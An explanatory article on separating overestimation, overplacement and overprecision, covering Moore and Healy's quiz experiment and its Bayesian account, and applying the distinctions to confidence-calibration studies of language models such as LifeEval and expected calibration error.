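# Measuring overestimation, overplacement and overprecision in AI systems

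## Three kinds of overconfidence, and why one confidence rating mixes them

Overconfidence is confidence beyond what the facts justify. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance to events that happen half the time is overconfident, and so is a driver who wrongly thinks she is the best on the road. Psychologists have studied overconfidence since at least the 1970s, and researchers have offered it as an explanation for wars, strikes, lawsuits, failed businesses and stock-market bubbles. More recently, computer scientists have begun to look for it in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People who use these systems often have little besides the model's apparent confidence to help them decide whether to trust an answer.

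The forecaster and the driver are making different mistakes, but for a long time researchers called both overconfidence. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) sorted the existing studies by what they had measured and found three different errors: overestimation, overplacement and overprecision. A ten-question quiz can show all three.

### The three errors on one quiz

A student takes the quiz and, before she sees her mark, believes she got five questions right, but she got three. This is overestimation, which means expecting a higher score or success rate than one achieves. We measure it by subtracting the actual score from the expected score, which gives two points here. A negative result would mean she had underestimated herself. Her own actual score is all we need to check her estimate.

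Overplacement is believing oneself further ahead of others than one is. Suppose the student also thinks that the class averaged four, when it actually averaged three. She believes she is one point ahead of the class but is level with it, so she overplaces herself by one point. Overplacement is measured against the real difference between her score and other people's, so a student who correctly thinks she beat the class by two points has made no error. If the first student had instead guessed that the class averaged six, she would still have overestimated her own score, but she would have underplaced herself. Surveys in which most people rate themselves above the median don't compare each person's belief with the real difference. A majority cannot be above the median, so some respondents must be wrong, but the survey does not show which ones.

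Overprecision is being surer of an estimate than its accuracy warrants. Suppose the student is 90% sure that she scored between four and six. Her actual score of three falls outside that range, but one miss is weak evidence of overprecision, because a 90% range should miss one time in ten. Overprecision is therefore measured by how often the true value falls inside the range across many quizzes or many students. Moore and Healy give the example of 100 students who are all at least 90% sure that they scored below five. If 20 of them scored above five, the group is overprecise. These students are too sure that they did badly, which makes "overconfidence" an awkward name for the error. In *The End of Overconfidence*, a review of a book by Moore, Krueger and Heck call overprecision the least intuitive of the three kinds. People do not routinely attach a range and a probability to their estimates,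 they remark, so somebody has to ask for them.

A credible interval is a range that the respondent says holds the true value with a given probability. Many papers call it a confidence interval or a prediction interval. The stated probability, such as 90%, is the interval's nominal level, and the share of intervals that contain the true value is their coverage. One way to get an interval is to ask for quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. If a person's 5% quantile for the length of the Nile is 5,000 kilometres, she thinks there is a 5% chance that the river is shorter than that. If her 95% quantile is 7,500 kilometres, her central 90% interval runs from 5,000 to 7,500 kilometres.

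Moore and Healy's formal definitions represent a belief about a quiz score as a probability distribution over the scores from zero to ten. Overestimation is a mean that is too high. Overplacement is the amount by which the mean for oneself exceeds the mean for others, minus the real difference in scores. Overprecision is a distribution that is too narrow. Measuring these in a language model requires only that it output an estimate on request, whether or not it has beliefs in the sense that a student does. "Expects" and "is sure" are shorthand for that output.

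### Item confidence, the confidence gap and calibration

Most studies ask a question and then ask how likely the answer is to be correct, rather than asking for a score or a range. The reply is the item confidence, the stated probability that one particular answer is right. In a 1977 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and had them give the probability, from 50% to 100%, that their choice was correct. The scale starts at 50% because a pure guess between two options is right half the time.

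A researcher can compute the confidence gap from a set of such ratings by subtracting the share of correct answers from the average item confidence. Someone whose confidence averages 80% over ten questions and who gets six right has a gap of 20 percentage points. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) computed the same quantity for eleven language models, whose stated confidence averaged 88% and whose accuracy averaged 79%, a gap of nine points.

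Calibration is a stricter standard than a confidence gap of zero. A respondent is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it rates at 70% are correct, and likewise at every other level. This is separate from being good at the task. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model is perfectly calibrated if it always states 70% and is right 70% of the time, even though its ratings don't show which answers are wrong. A student can also have a confidence gap of zero and be poorly calibrated. Suppose she is 100% sure of five answers and 60% sure of another five, and gets four right in each group. Her average confidence and her accuracy are both 80%, but she is off by 20 points at each level. A common summary called expected calibration error detects these errors because it groups answers by stated confidence and averages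 the size of the mismatch in each group, ignoring its sign, which gives 20 points for this student.

### Why a single rating mixes two errors

A positive confidence gap shows that something is wrong, but it is hard to tell which of the three errors is responsible. It isn't overplacement, because nobody has asked about other people. Moore and Healy argue that overestimation and overprecision are "one and the same" in this format. Being too sure that an answer is right means overestimating one's chance of having got it right.

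The algebra of a single question shows why. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. If a respondent states a probability *p* of being right, her expected score is *p*. The variance, *p*(1 − *p*), measures how spread out her belief is. It is largest at 50% and falls to zero as *p* approaches 100%. Moving from 70% to 90% therefore raises her expected score from 0.7 to 0.9 and also cuts the variance from 0.21 to 0.09. Because one number fixes both the mean and the spread, she cannot report them separately.

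Moore and Healy require that, if two errors are distinct, any measure of them must let a respondent commit one without the other, for example by being too sure of having done badly. The absinthe question doesn't allow this, because anyone who is 90% sure that "precious stone" is wrong is also 90% sure that "liqueur" is right, and would switch to that answer.

The problem is slightly smaller when people rate their chance of succeeding at a task, because they can then answer below 50%. A mathematician who gives herself a 2% chance on problems that she would solve one time in three is too sure and also underrates herself. But a single number still determines both the mean and the spread, except that below 50% they fall together instead of moving in opposite directions. The problem arises because there are only two outcomes, right and wrong, not because people are asked about one item at a time.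 Moore and Healy note that runners can estimate their race times, and test takers can estimate how far their numerical answers are from the truth. People can be more or less sure of such estimates, whether the estimates are too high or too low.

Much research used the two-outcome format anyway. Moore and Healy searched a database of psychology papers for the word "overconfidence" and got 365 hits, 72% of them empirical studies. By their count, about 64% of the empirical studies examined overestimation, 5% overplacement and 31% overprecision. About 74% of the overestimation studies measured it with item confidence. So close to half of all the empirical work on overconfidence up to 2008 (74% of 64%) used a measure that cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. The 5% figure probably understates research on overplacement, because many psychologists studied it under another name. A search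 for "better-than-average" found another 146 articles.

The distinction matters because the three errors do not always rise and fall together, although Moore and Healy report that researchers routinely assumed they did. In their own experiment, people overestimated their scores on hard quizzes but placed themselves too low relative to others. More recently, however, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026, *Cognition*) find stable differences between people in each form of overconfidence, and a common core across the three. The two findings are compatible, because a person may be more overconfident than her neighbour on every measure even though a harder quiz pushes both of them towards overestimation and away from overplacement. Researchers can look for the common core only after measuring each form separately.

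### Questions about the whole test

The solution is to ask about something with more than two possible values, and the obvious choice is the score on the whole quiz. Michael and colleagues describe the simplest form of this method, which is to ask respondents what they think they scored and then how certain they are of that estimate. Their example is a student who is convinced that she failed an exam that she actually passed. She has underestimated her score and is far too sure of her estimate. Ratings on two-option questions could not show this combination.

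*Overconfidence over the lifespan* (Prims and Moore, 2017) gives a fuller version, in which the student is sure that she scored below 60% and came last in the class. She actually got 75% and finished around the average. Her judgment shows underestimation, underplacement and overprecision at once. To give a single verdict on whether she is overconfident, a researcher would have to say which error they meant.

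Adding up a respondent's item ratings can recover the score she expects, but not how sure she is of it. If her probabilities are consistent, the ones she states for ten questions must sum to her expected score, so ten ratings of 70% imply an expected score of seven. If she thinks the questions are unrelated, her belief about the total has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and a score of two would very much surprise her. If she thinks they all depend on one idea that she has either understood or not, she sees a 70% chance of ten and a 30% chance of zero, and the standard deviation is about 4.6 points. The ten ratings are identical in both cases, so the only way to distinguish them is to ask her about the total.

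People's answers are often inconsistent, too. Moore and Healy cite earlier research that found more overconfidence when people rated the probability that each answer was right than when they estimated how many they had got right. They suggest that overprecision might explain the difference, because it inflates the item ratings. If so, part of what the older literature reported as overestimation was overprecision.

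Moore and Healy claim only that questions about a set of items "can reduce" the confound, and the modest wording seems right. An interval can miss the truth because it is too narrow or because it is in the wrong place. A student who always expects two points too many, and always gives a range of one point either side of her estimate, will miss every time. By the definition she is overprecise, since she is surer than her accuracy warrants, but her range misses because she overestimates her score. A researcher who records both the expected score and the range can at least see this.

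### Sure of a fact, or sure of one's own score

A respondent can be overprecise about facts in the world or about its own performance. Researchers have usually studied the first kind, for example by asking how long the Nile is, collecting 90% intervals, and counting how many contain the answer. In the studies that Moore and Healy review, fewer than half do. In Moore and Healy's own experiment, people were also overprecise about their quiz scores. The ranges that came closest to 90% confidence contained the actual score 73.1% of the time. One kind of overprecision can occur without the other. For example, a respondent might know very well how uncertain its knowledge of geography is and still be much too certain of its score on a geography quiz.

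Overprecision about one's own score is the harder of the two to measure. Prims and Moore explain that each participant has just one actual score, so there is no distribution of true scores to compare with the one the participant reported. They therefore asked people about the score of a randomly selected other participant, because the true spread of other participants' scores is known. In their first study, in which 183 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs, the result depended on the measure. People's distributions for others' scores were wider than the real spread, which is underprecision. Yet the same people were on average 46% sure of the single score they thought most likely for themselves, and it was correct 18% of the time. This is less of a problem with a language model, because an evaluator can run the same model on the same quiz many times and see how its score varies.

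### The same confound in tests of language models

Evaluators of language models adopted the item-confidence format almost unchanged. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the standard calibration metrics need a confidence score for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is correct. The confidence score may be a percentage that the model writes out, or it may come from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive piece of text as it generates the answer, and the two can disagree. Either way, each answer gets only one number, so the same confound remains. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also looked at nine recent technical reports and model cards and found that none reported calibration. They want every benchmark result to include a calibration score, which would be a clear improvement but would not show which kind of error the score reflected.

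Current papers label the same measurement differently. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) asked five models for their confidence in their answers to reasoning problems, and report that all five "overestimate the probability that their answer is correct", by between 20% and 60%. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), a study of how well people judge AI-generated video, uses the same subtraction, certainty minus correctness on each video, but calls the result overprecision. The paper acknowledges that this approach cannot cleanly separate excessive certainty from overestimation. It also measures overestimation separately, using participants' estimates of the share they had got right. The two measures averaged 0.012 and −0.006, both close to zero, so the choice of label makes little difference to the average in this sample, but it matters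 more when the gap between certainty and correctness is large.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra forecast its own success on open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. Across the 87 problems in the main analysis, the model's average stated chance of resolving a problem was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It produced nine. Khaitan and colleagues describe the model both as overconfident and as having overestimated its ability. The second description is surely fair, since 54 is far more than nine. But the forecasts alone don't show how sure the model was that the total would be near 54. If they were independent, they imply a 95% range of roughly 45 to 62, and Khaitan and colleagues put the chance of so few successes at about one in 10²⁴. But the forecasts might all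 have depended on a single uncertainty, such as whether the model was any good at this kind of mathematics. In that case, the same 87 forecasts are consistent with a very wide range for the total, and with much less overprecision. Asking the model how many problems it expected to solve, and within what range, would have helped to settle this.

Michael and three colleagues, including Moore of the 2008 paper, acknowledge in their discussion section that the item ratings behind their nine-point gap "perfectly confound" overestimation and overprecision. They ask that future studies of language models measure the forms of overconfidence separately, and suggest the expected score and the certainty attached to it as one starting point.

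## The quiz experiment that measured all three, and the theory behind it

Before 2008, studies of overconfidence had produced seemingly contradictory results. On hard tasks, people thought they had done better than they had, but also thought they were worse than others. In one study that Moore and Healy cite, college students put their chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon at 6% on average. On easy tasks, people underestimated their performance but overplaced themselves. Psychologists call overestimation on hard tasks and underestimation on easy ones the hard-easy effect.

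These results came from different studies of different tasks. Moore and Healy note in *Bayesian Overconfidence*, a shorter paper on the same experiment, that the strongest evidence of overestimation came from tasks where success was rare, and the strongest evidence of overplacement from tasks where success was common. To find out how the errors were related, they needed to measure all three in the same people on the same quizzes.

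### Eighteen quizzes and eleven sliders

Moore and Healy recruited 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student took 18 ten-question quizzes, three on each of six topics, including science, films and sports. One quiz on each topic was easy, one medium and one hard. The order was random, except that every block of three quizzes contained one of each difficulty.

Before each quiz, a participant used 11 sliders, one for every possible score from zero to ten, to show how likely she thought she was to get each score. When she moved one slider, the others adjusted to keep the total at 100%. She did the same for the score of a randomly selected person who had already taken that quiz. After the quiz, but before she knew her score, she gave both sets of probabilities again. She then marked her own answers and estimated the other person's score one last time. Each round ended with full feedback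 on both scores, her rank and her earnings.

Participants could earn up to $25 a round for ranking high on the quiz, and up to $2 for each set of probabilities. The payment for a set of probabilities, in dollars, was

1 + 2*p* − (sum of the squares of all 11 probabilities),

where *p* is the probability that the participant gave to the score that actually occurred. Suppose she believes that she has a 70% chance of having scored eight and a 30% chance of having scored seven. If she reports this, she earns $1.82 for an eight and $1.02 for a seven, or $1.58 on average. If she exaggerates and puts 100% on eight, she earns $2 or nothing, and her average falls to $1.40. Statisticians call a rule like this a proper scoring rule, because respondents expect the best score when they report what they really believe. This particular one is the quadratic scoring rule. It rewards honesty only if participants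 care about their average winnings, and a cautious person might still spread her probabilities a little to avoid the risk of getting nothing.

Participants could also cheat by predicting a score of zero and then answering every question wrong on purpose, which would earn them $4 for two perfect predictions. But trying to do well on the quiz was worth $12.50 on average, and few people seem to have cheated this way. Of the 492 easy quizzes, only 11 ended in a score of zero or one, and in only three of those had the participant predicted a score below two.

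To find a participant's expected score, Moore and Healy multiplied each possible score by its stated probability and added up the results. Subtracting her actual score gave her overestimation, and for overplacement they used the formula

overplacement = (E[own] − E[other]) − (own score − other's score),

where E[own] and E[other] are the scores she expected for herself and for the other person. The same formula, with its terms rearranged, makes overplacement equal to her overestimation of herself minus her overestimation of the other person. She can therefore overestimate her own score and still underplace herself, as long as she overestimates the other person's score by more.

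Earlier studies had usually asked people to compare themselves with a group or its average member. Moore and Healy asked about one random individual instead, because their theory concerns beliefs about individuals. An average varies much less than individual scores do, so a student might be fairly sure of the class average but quite unsure how any one classmate did. A participant who doesn't know whom she has been paired with also does best to report the full spread of scores she expects among other people, which researchers can compare with the real spread. The disadvantage is that a single opponent may be unusually good or bad. On the medium quizzes, overplacement averaged 0.04 points with a standard deviation of 3.91, so researchers can learn very little about a person from one result.

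### Opposite errors on easy and hard quizzes

The averages below combine the results in the 2008 paper with the fuller list of estimates in Moore and Healy's shorter paper.

| Average, in points out of ten | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 8.86 | 5.92 | 0.71 |
| Own score expected before the quiz | 5.16 | 5.30 | 5.63 |
| Own score expected after the quiz | 8.64 | 5.93 | 1.50 |
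| Other's score expected after the quiz | 8.26 | 6.15 | 2.95 |
| Overestimation | −0.22 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Overplacement | 0.48 | 0.04 | −1.36 |

On the hard quizzes, participants overestimated and underplaced themselves. On the easy quizzes they made the opposite errors, though smaller ones. On the medium quizzes, both kinds of error averaged close to zero.

The medium quizzes also show why the formula subtracts the real difference in scores. Participants expected to score 0.22 points less than the other person, and the shorter paper counts this as underplacement because it doesn't correct for the real difference. Judging by the figures, though, the other people really had scored about a quarter of a point more. When Moore and Healy allowed for this in the 2008 paper, the underplacement disappeared.

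Across the 18 quizzes, overestimation and overplacement had a correlation of −.64, so quizzes that produced more of one tended to produce less of the other. Among people taking the same quiz, however, the average correlation was +.29. Moore and Healy attribute this positive correlation to the way the measures are calculated, since a higher expected score raises both and a higher actual score lowers both. A researcher who used only one quiz would conclude that the two errors increase together, and would miss that they move in opposite directions as the difficulty changes.

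Experience did little to reduce these errors. Participants underplaced themselves by 1.46 points on hard quizzes in the first block and by 1.39 points in the last, despite the feedback in between. Their overestimation on hard quizzes fell from 1.15 points in the first block to 0.69 in the second, then stayed at about that level, and Moore and Healy found no steady trend.

Participants overestimated their scores by only about 0.2 points on average across the three difficulties. The same people would have looked clearly overconfident about their scores if they had taken only the hard quizzes, and slightly underconfident if they had taken only the easy ones. A language model tested only on hard benchmarks may likewise look more overconfident about its scores than it would across a range of difficulties.

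### Why estimates shrink toward what people expected

Moore and Healy's explanation is that people have imperfect information about their own performance and even worse information about other people's. The less information someone has, the closer her estimate should stay to what she expected beforehand. If a quiz turns out to be very hard, she lowers her estimate of her own score, though not quite far enough, and lowers her estimate of other people's scores even less. She therefore overestimates her own score and believes she did worse than the others.

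The formal version treats a score as the sum of two parts. The first is the ease of the quiz, which is the average score people get on it. The second, the personal part, is a participant's skill and luck relative to others, which she expects to be zero. Before the quiz, she expects a score of *m*, her prior mean. When she finishes, she has a gut feeling about her score, *y*, which equals her true score plus a random error. We assume that quiz ease, the personal part and the error are normally distributed, with variances *vS*, *vL* and *vE*.

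Bayes's law, the rule of probability for revising beliefs when evidence comes in, then gives her best estimate of her own score:

own estimate = *w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *y*, where *w* = *vE* / (*vS* + *vL* + *vE*).

The weight on the prior, *w*, is the share of the variation in gut feelings that comes from error. Her estimate for another person has the same form but a different weight:

estimate for other = *u* × *m* + (1 − *u*) × *y*, where *u* = (*vL* + *vE*) / (*vS* + *vL* + *vE*).

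Her gut feeling is relevant to the other person's score only because they took the same quiz. She can't infer his skill or luck from her own, so hers count as noise along with the error. This makes *u* larger than *w*, and her estimate for him stays closer to the prior.

Suppose that the prior mean is 5 and that the variances are 4 for quiz ease, 1 for the personal part and 1 for the error. The weight on the prior is then one sixth for her own score and one third for the other person's. On a hard quiz where both of them score 1, her gut feeling will on average be 1, and her estimates will be 1.67 for herself and 2.33 for him. She overestimates her score by 0.67 and underplaces herself by 0.67. On an easy quiz where both score 9, her estimates are 8.33 and 7.67, so she underestimates her score and overplaces herself, again by 0.67 each. (The two errors are the same size only because the personal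 part and the error have equal variances here.)

The 2008 paper gives the weight for self-estimates as (*vL* + *vE*)/(*vS* + *vL* + *vE*). This seems to be a mistake, since under the stated assumptions this formula is the weight for estimates of the other person. With the printed weight, a participant who saw her score without error would still misjudge it, but Moore and Healy write that she would not. The mistake doesn't change the direction of the predicted over- and underestimation.

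Even a participant who knows her own score should misjudge how she compares with others, because she can't tell how much of the score was due to the quiz and how much to her. With the same variances, someone who knows that she scored 1 should guess 1.8 for the other person. The participants behaved much like this. After marking their own hard quizzes, on which they averaged 0.71, they expected the other person to have scored 2.35.

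A rational person can't correct for this tendency because she doesn't know her true score. In the model, people who finish a quiz with a gut feeling of nine have true scores that average 8.33. Scores far above the prior mean are rare, so more of these people scored eight and felt good about the quiz than scored ten and felt unsure. The right estimate for them is therefore 8.33. A researcher, however, groups people by true score. People who scored nine also give an average estimate of 8.33, which looks like underestimation. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, argues more generally that calibration scores are a good guide to how wrong people's judgments were but a flawed guide to how rational they were.

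Moore and Healy's predictions require only that people's estimates fall somewhere between what they expected and what the evidence suggests. The two researchers don't believe that people are perfect Bayesians.

### How well the model fits

The participants did revise their beliefs about themselves more than their beliefs about others. On hard quizzes, estimates of their own scores moved about 84% of the way from the starting point to the average actual score, while estimates of the other person's score moved 54% of the way. On easy quizzes, the figures were 94% and 84%. These percentages are calculated from the averages that Moore and Healy report.

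The simple model does not explain why estimates moved so much less on the hard quizzes. Moore and Healy suggest that people know when they have answered an easy question correctly, such as the capital of the United States, but are less able to judge their answer to a hard one, such as which album has outsold Michael Jackson's *Thriller*. In the model, this means the error in the gut feeling is larger on hard quizzes. The floor of the scale probably contributes too, because someone who scored zero cannot underestimate her score. When the average is 0.71, almost any uncertainty pushes estimates upward. Moore and Healy intend the theory to cover quantities without a floor, such as profits, but this experiment did not test it on any.

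Participants' estimates of their own scores followed their actual scores closely (a coefficient of .86) and depended slightly on the prior (.08). Their estimates of the other person's score depended on the prior (.28), their own score (.31) and how easy the quiz actually was (.35). In the simple model, the ease of the quiz should affect these estimates only through a participant's own performance, so participants must have had some other clue to it, presumably from reading the questions and imagining how others would do.

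The theory also implies that people who are less sure of their scores should give estimates closer to the prior and make larger errors. Participants who gave wider ranges for their own scores did underestimate more on easy quizzes (a correlation of .45) and overestimate more on hard ones (.47). This is weaker support than it appears, because a wide range near the bottom of the scale can only extend upward.

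The same reasoning could explain some puzzling findings outside the laboratory. Smokers, for example, overestimate their chance of getting lung cancer but believe they are at less risk than other smokers. Moore and Healy point out that this would follow if people overestimate a small probability for themselves and overestimate it even more for others because they know less about them.

### Random error and trick questions

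Other researchers had already explained the hard-easy effect without reference to prior expectations. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, started from two lines of research. Studies that grouped judgments by how likely the event really was had generally found people underconfident, while studies that grouped them by stated confidence had generally found people overconfident. Random error can produce both results from the same data. Suppose a person's private judgments are perfectly calibrated, but she makes random errors when turning them into numbers. On questions that she is certain to get right, her average stated confidence will be below 100%, because errors can only lower it. But some of the answers that she rates at 100% will be wrong, because errors raised some of those ratings.

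*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) describes how such slips create a hard-easy effect when people rate their confidence in answers to two-option questions from 50% to 100%. The slips can only make people look underconfident on questions everyone gets right, and can only make them look overconfident on questions where they are guessing and so are right half the time. The switch between the two should come at around 75% correct, where a well-known 1977 study had found it.

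A second artefact comes from plotting the confidence gap against the share of correct answers, which is itself part of the gap. Suppose everyone knows 75% of the answers and is 75% confident, but some people score 80% and others 70% by luck. The lucky ones look underconfident by five points and the unlucky ones overconfident by five. The plot then shows a hard-easy effect even though nobody is biased. Moore and Healy's comparison avoids this problem because they fixed the difficulty of each quiz in advance and averaged over many participants.

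Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, attributed overconfidence to the choice of questions. In their theory, people who don't know an answer rely on a cue. Asked which of two German cities is larger, a person might recall that only one has a football team in the top league. At the time, the city with the team was larger in 91% of such pairs, so someone who always chose it and reported 91% confidence would be well calibrated. But quiz writers like surprising questions, such as whether New York or Rome is farther north. Rome is, and almost everyone gets it wrong. Cues that usually work will fail on many such questions, and people who trust them will be overconfident.

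To test this, they gave 80 students in Konstanz 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study and 300 questions about the populations of randomly chosen West German cities. On the general-knowledge questions, the students' average confidence was 66.7%, but they answered 52.9% correctly. On the city questions, their average confidence was 70.8% and they answered 71.7% correctly.

After every 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had got right. On the general-knowledge questions, these estimates were only about one too low, although their item confidence was far too high. On the city questions, where their item confidence was accurate, they underestimated their totals by about nine. Gigerenzer and colleagues explain that people judge a total by how they have done on similar tests in the past, an idea very close to Moore and Healy's prior. The city questions were easier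 than the tests the students were used to, but their estimates stayed near their usual scores.

Griffin and Tversky objected that the city questions were easier than the others, so the hard-easy effect alone might explain why they showed no confidence gap. Juslin and colleagues tested this with 95 sets of results from questions that researchers had selected and 35 from questions drawn at random from a natural set, such as all countries. Average confidence was 73% for both kinds, but accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones. Among hard sets matched at about 65% accuracy, confidence exceeded accuracy by ten points on selected questions and five on random ones. How researchers choose questions therefore seems to matter apart from difficulty, but random selection doesn't remove all the overconfidence on hard sets.

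They then corrected the random sets from their own laboratory for the two artefacts. The confidence gap fell by 0.63 points for every extra point of accuracy before the correction and by 0.20 points after it, with a margin of error that included zero. This is strong evidence that artefacts produce much of the hard-easy effect in item confidence on two-option questions. It is less relevant to Moore and Healy's result, which comes from estimates of whole quiz scores.

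Moore and Healy regard both accounts as compatible with theirs. Random error makes self-estimates less extreme than true scores, and a quiz full of trick questions is harder than people expect. Their own theory also explains overplacement, so that part most needs testing. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, repeated a 1999 study, this time with 756 American online workers, and confirmed that people rate themselves above average on easy abilities and below average on difficult ones. These ratings fit the theory, but there were no real scores to compare them with, so the study could not measure how large anyone's error was. Grieco and Hogarth tested the theory more directly in four experiments. The theory predicted people's estimates of their own performance well, but they found no overplacement, even on easy tasks. The evidence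 therefore supports the theory's explanation of over- and underestimation better than its explanation of overplacement.

### Overprecision, which the theory leaves unexplained

The participants were also too sure of their estimates. Moore and Healy took ranges of scores from the sliders. On average, participants were 90.5% confident in these ranges, which covered 3.11 of the 11 possible scores, but the ranges contained the actual score only 73.1% of the time. Confidence exceeded accuracy on easy, medium and hard quizzes, so overprecision, unlike the other two errors, did not reverse with difficulty.

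Overprecision depended heavily on when participants gave their estimates. Ranges given before a quiz contained the actual score 55.1% of the time. This rose to 85.6% for ranges given after the quiz, not far below the stated confidence. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from predictions about quizzes that participants had not yet seen. They could have learned from earlier rounds that very high and very low scores were both common, and given wider ranges.

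Moore and Healy say that their theory has "little to say" about when overprecision will occur. With the variances in the example above, she should give a 90% range of about 1.5 points either side of her estimate. If those variances are right, the range will contain her true score 90% of the time over many quizzes, even though her estimates shrink toward the prior. She becomes overprecise only if she underestimates some source of uncertainty, and the model doesn't explain why she would, because it takes her beliefs about the variances as given.

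In the model, overprecision can reduce overestimation. If the quiz-taker believes that the error in her gut feeling has a variance of 0.25 when it is really 1, her average estimate on a hard quiz where she scores 1 falls from 1.67 to 1.19, and her range is only 0.8 points either side. She overestimates her score by less because she trusts her gut feeling too much. Moore and Healy conclude that overprecision reduces both overestimation and overplacement, citing the smaller errors of participants who gave narrow ranges. But participants can also give narrow ranges because they have good information, and these correlations don't separate them from participants who were too sure.

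Moore (2022), in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, later proposed a separate explanation, that people are too sure because they neglect the many ways they could be wrong, which are hard to consider all at once. It is less clear whether overprecision is a single trait. Li, Hale and Moore, in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, found some stability in people's overconfidence across subjects and over time, but little agreement between different measures of overprecision. A person who looks overprecise on one measure may therefore not look overprecise on another.

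## Overestimation: the score a model expects against the score it gets

An evaluator who gives a language model a test of 20 questions can check whether it overestimates its score in three ways. She can ask for a confidence rating after every answer and compute the confidence gap. She can ask the model before the test how many answers it will get right. Or she can ask it after the test, before she reveals the score, how many it got right.

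The confidence gap gets the most data from a short test, because every question adds a rating. The ratings also show whether the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. But on right-or-wrong questions, the gap mixes overestimation with overprecision. A forecast of the total score avoids this, because the evaluator compares the expected score with the actual score, regardless of how sure the model was of its forecast. A forecast can still be wrong because the model misjudged what the questions would be like, rather than its own ability. An estimate made after the test largely removes that problem, since the model has by then read and answered every question. Comparing this estimate with the forecast also shows whether taking the test changed the score the model expects. However, each run yields only one forecast and one later estimate, so measuring overestimation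 from totals requires many runs or many tests.

### The confidence gap in eleven models

Michael and colleagues found the nine-point gap in models from 2024 and early 2025, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 3 to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They used six sets of questions: true-or-false trivia, science questions, logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, reading comprehension from the SAT, a set of ready-made answers to check, and a new test called LifeEval.

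The gap varied widely between the sets. The models were overconfident on the logic puzzles, where they averaged 58.6% correct, and underconfident on the science questions and the reading comprehension, where they did very well. Llama 3.1 8B, by far the smallest model, was the only exception. This pattern is the hard-easy effect again, so the nine-point gap depends on the mix of tests as well as on the models. With more science questions, it would have been smaller.

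The models were also overconfident about the ready-made answers. About half of these answers were deliberately false, and the models had to give the probability that each one was correct. Rating too many of them as true seems to me a different error from overestimation, because the model is trusting somebody else's text too much rather than overestimating its score on its own answers.

### LifeEval

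Logic puzzles and science questions differ in more than difficulty. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the kind of question the same. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and the model guesses the age at death. It then gives the probability that the true age at death is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of its guess.

The researchers checked this probability against life tables from the US Social Security Administration. Suppose a man has reached 80, the model guesses that he will die at 88, and the guess must be within five years. For every age from 83 to 93, they multiplied the chance that such a man lives to that age by the chance that he then dies at it. The total is the actual probability that the guess is close enough. A single LifeEval question can therefore show how far off the model's stated probability is,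 whereas answers on an ordinary quiz are only right or wrong, so a researcher needs many of them to learn whether 70% was a reasonable rating.

When a guess had to be within one year of the correct answer, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the actual probability of being right was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. Confidence therefore rose by 46 points from the hardest questions to the easiest, while the actual probability rose by 82. Random error in the ratings could produce some of this pattern, as it can in people.

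The best possible guesses would succeed only 56.8% of the time on average, and every model except Llama 3.1 8B scored between 53.0% and 54.5%. The models were about equally good at guessing and differed mainly in their confidence. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, stated 53.5% confidence on average and scored 54.2%, while the other six stated 66.5% and scored 52.8%.

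Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty. A model that guessed well but gave the same confidence to every question would have a slope of about 1, because each extra point of difficulty would add a point of overconfidence. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence hardly responded to difficulty. The average slope was 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the others.

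Some newer models also give similar confidence to all their answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of how six models judge authors' ages, found that stated confidence was a far better guide to which model had produced an answer than to whether the answer was correct. DeepSeek V4's ratings averaged 88.0%, with a standard deviation of only 5.2 points. Claude Fable 5's ratings averaged 67.7% and had a correlation of 0.12 with correctness. When ratings barely vary, the confidence gap mostly reflects how hard the test is. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) similarly found that, across six benchmarks, models that were more confident than others on one benchmark tended to be more confident on the rest, but a model's overall confidence was a poor guide to its overall performance.

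LifeEval also bears on overprecision, because each question asks how likely the true answer is to fall within a fixed range around the model's guess. The models were too sure of the narrow ranges and not sure enough of the wide ones. On average, they put 34% of the probability within a year of the guess and about 20% at more than 20 years from it, when the correct figures were about 10% and 8%. They would therefore look overprecise to a researcher who asked only about one year, and underprecise to one who asked only about 20 years.

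### What expected calibration error leaves out

Many papers report expected calibration error (ECE) instead of the confidence gap. With the answers grouped by stated confidence, as before, the formula is

ECE = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|.

Because ECE uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. On LifeEval, Claude Sonnet 4 had an ECE of 6.3 points and was underconfident by about four points on average. GPT-4o had an ECE of 8.5 points and was overconfident by about five.

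The ECE is never smaller than the size of the confidence gap, and the two are equal only if no two groups err in opposite directions. Both are therefore worth reporting. Claude Haiku 3's ECE on LifeEval was 26.7 points and its gap was about 27, so almost all of its error was overconfidence.

### When item ratings and totals disagree

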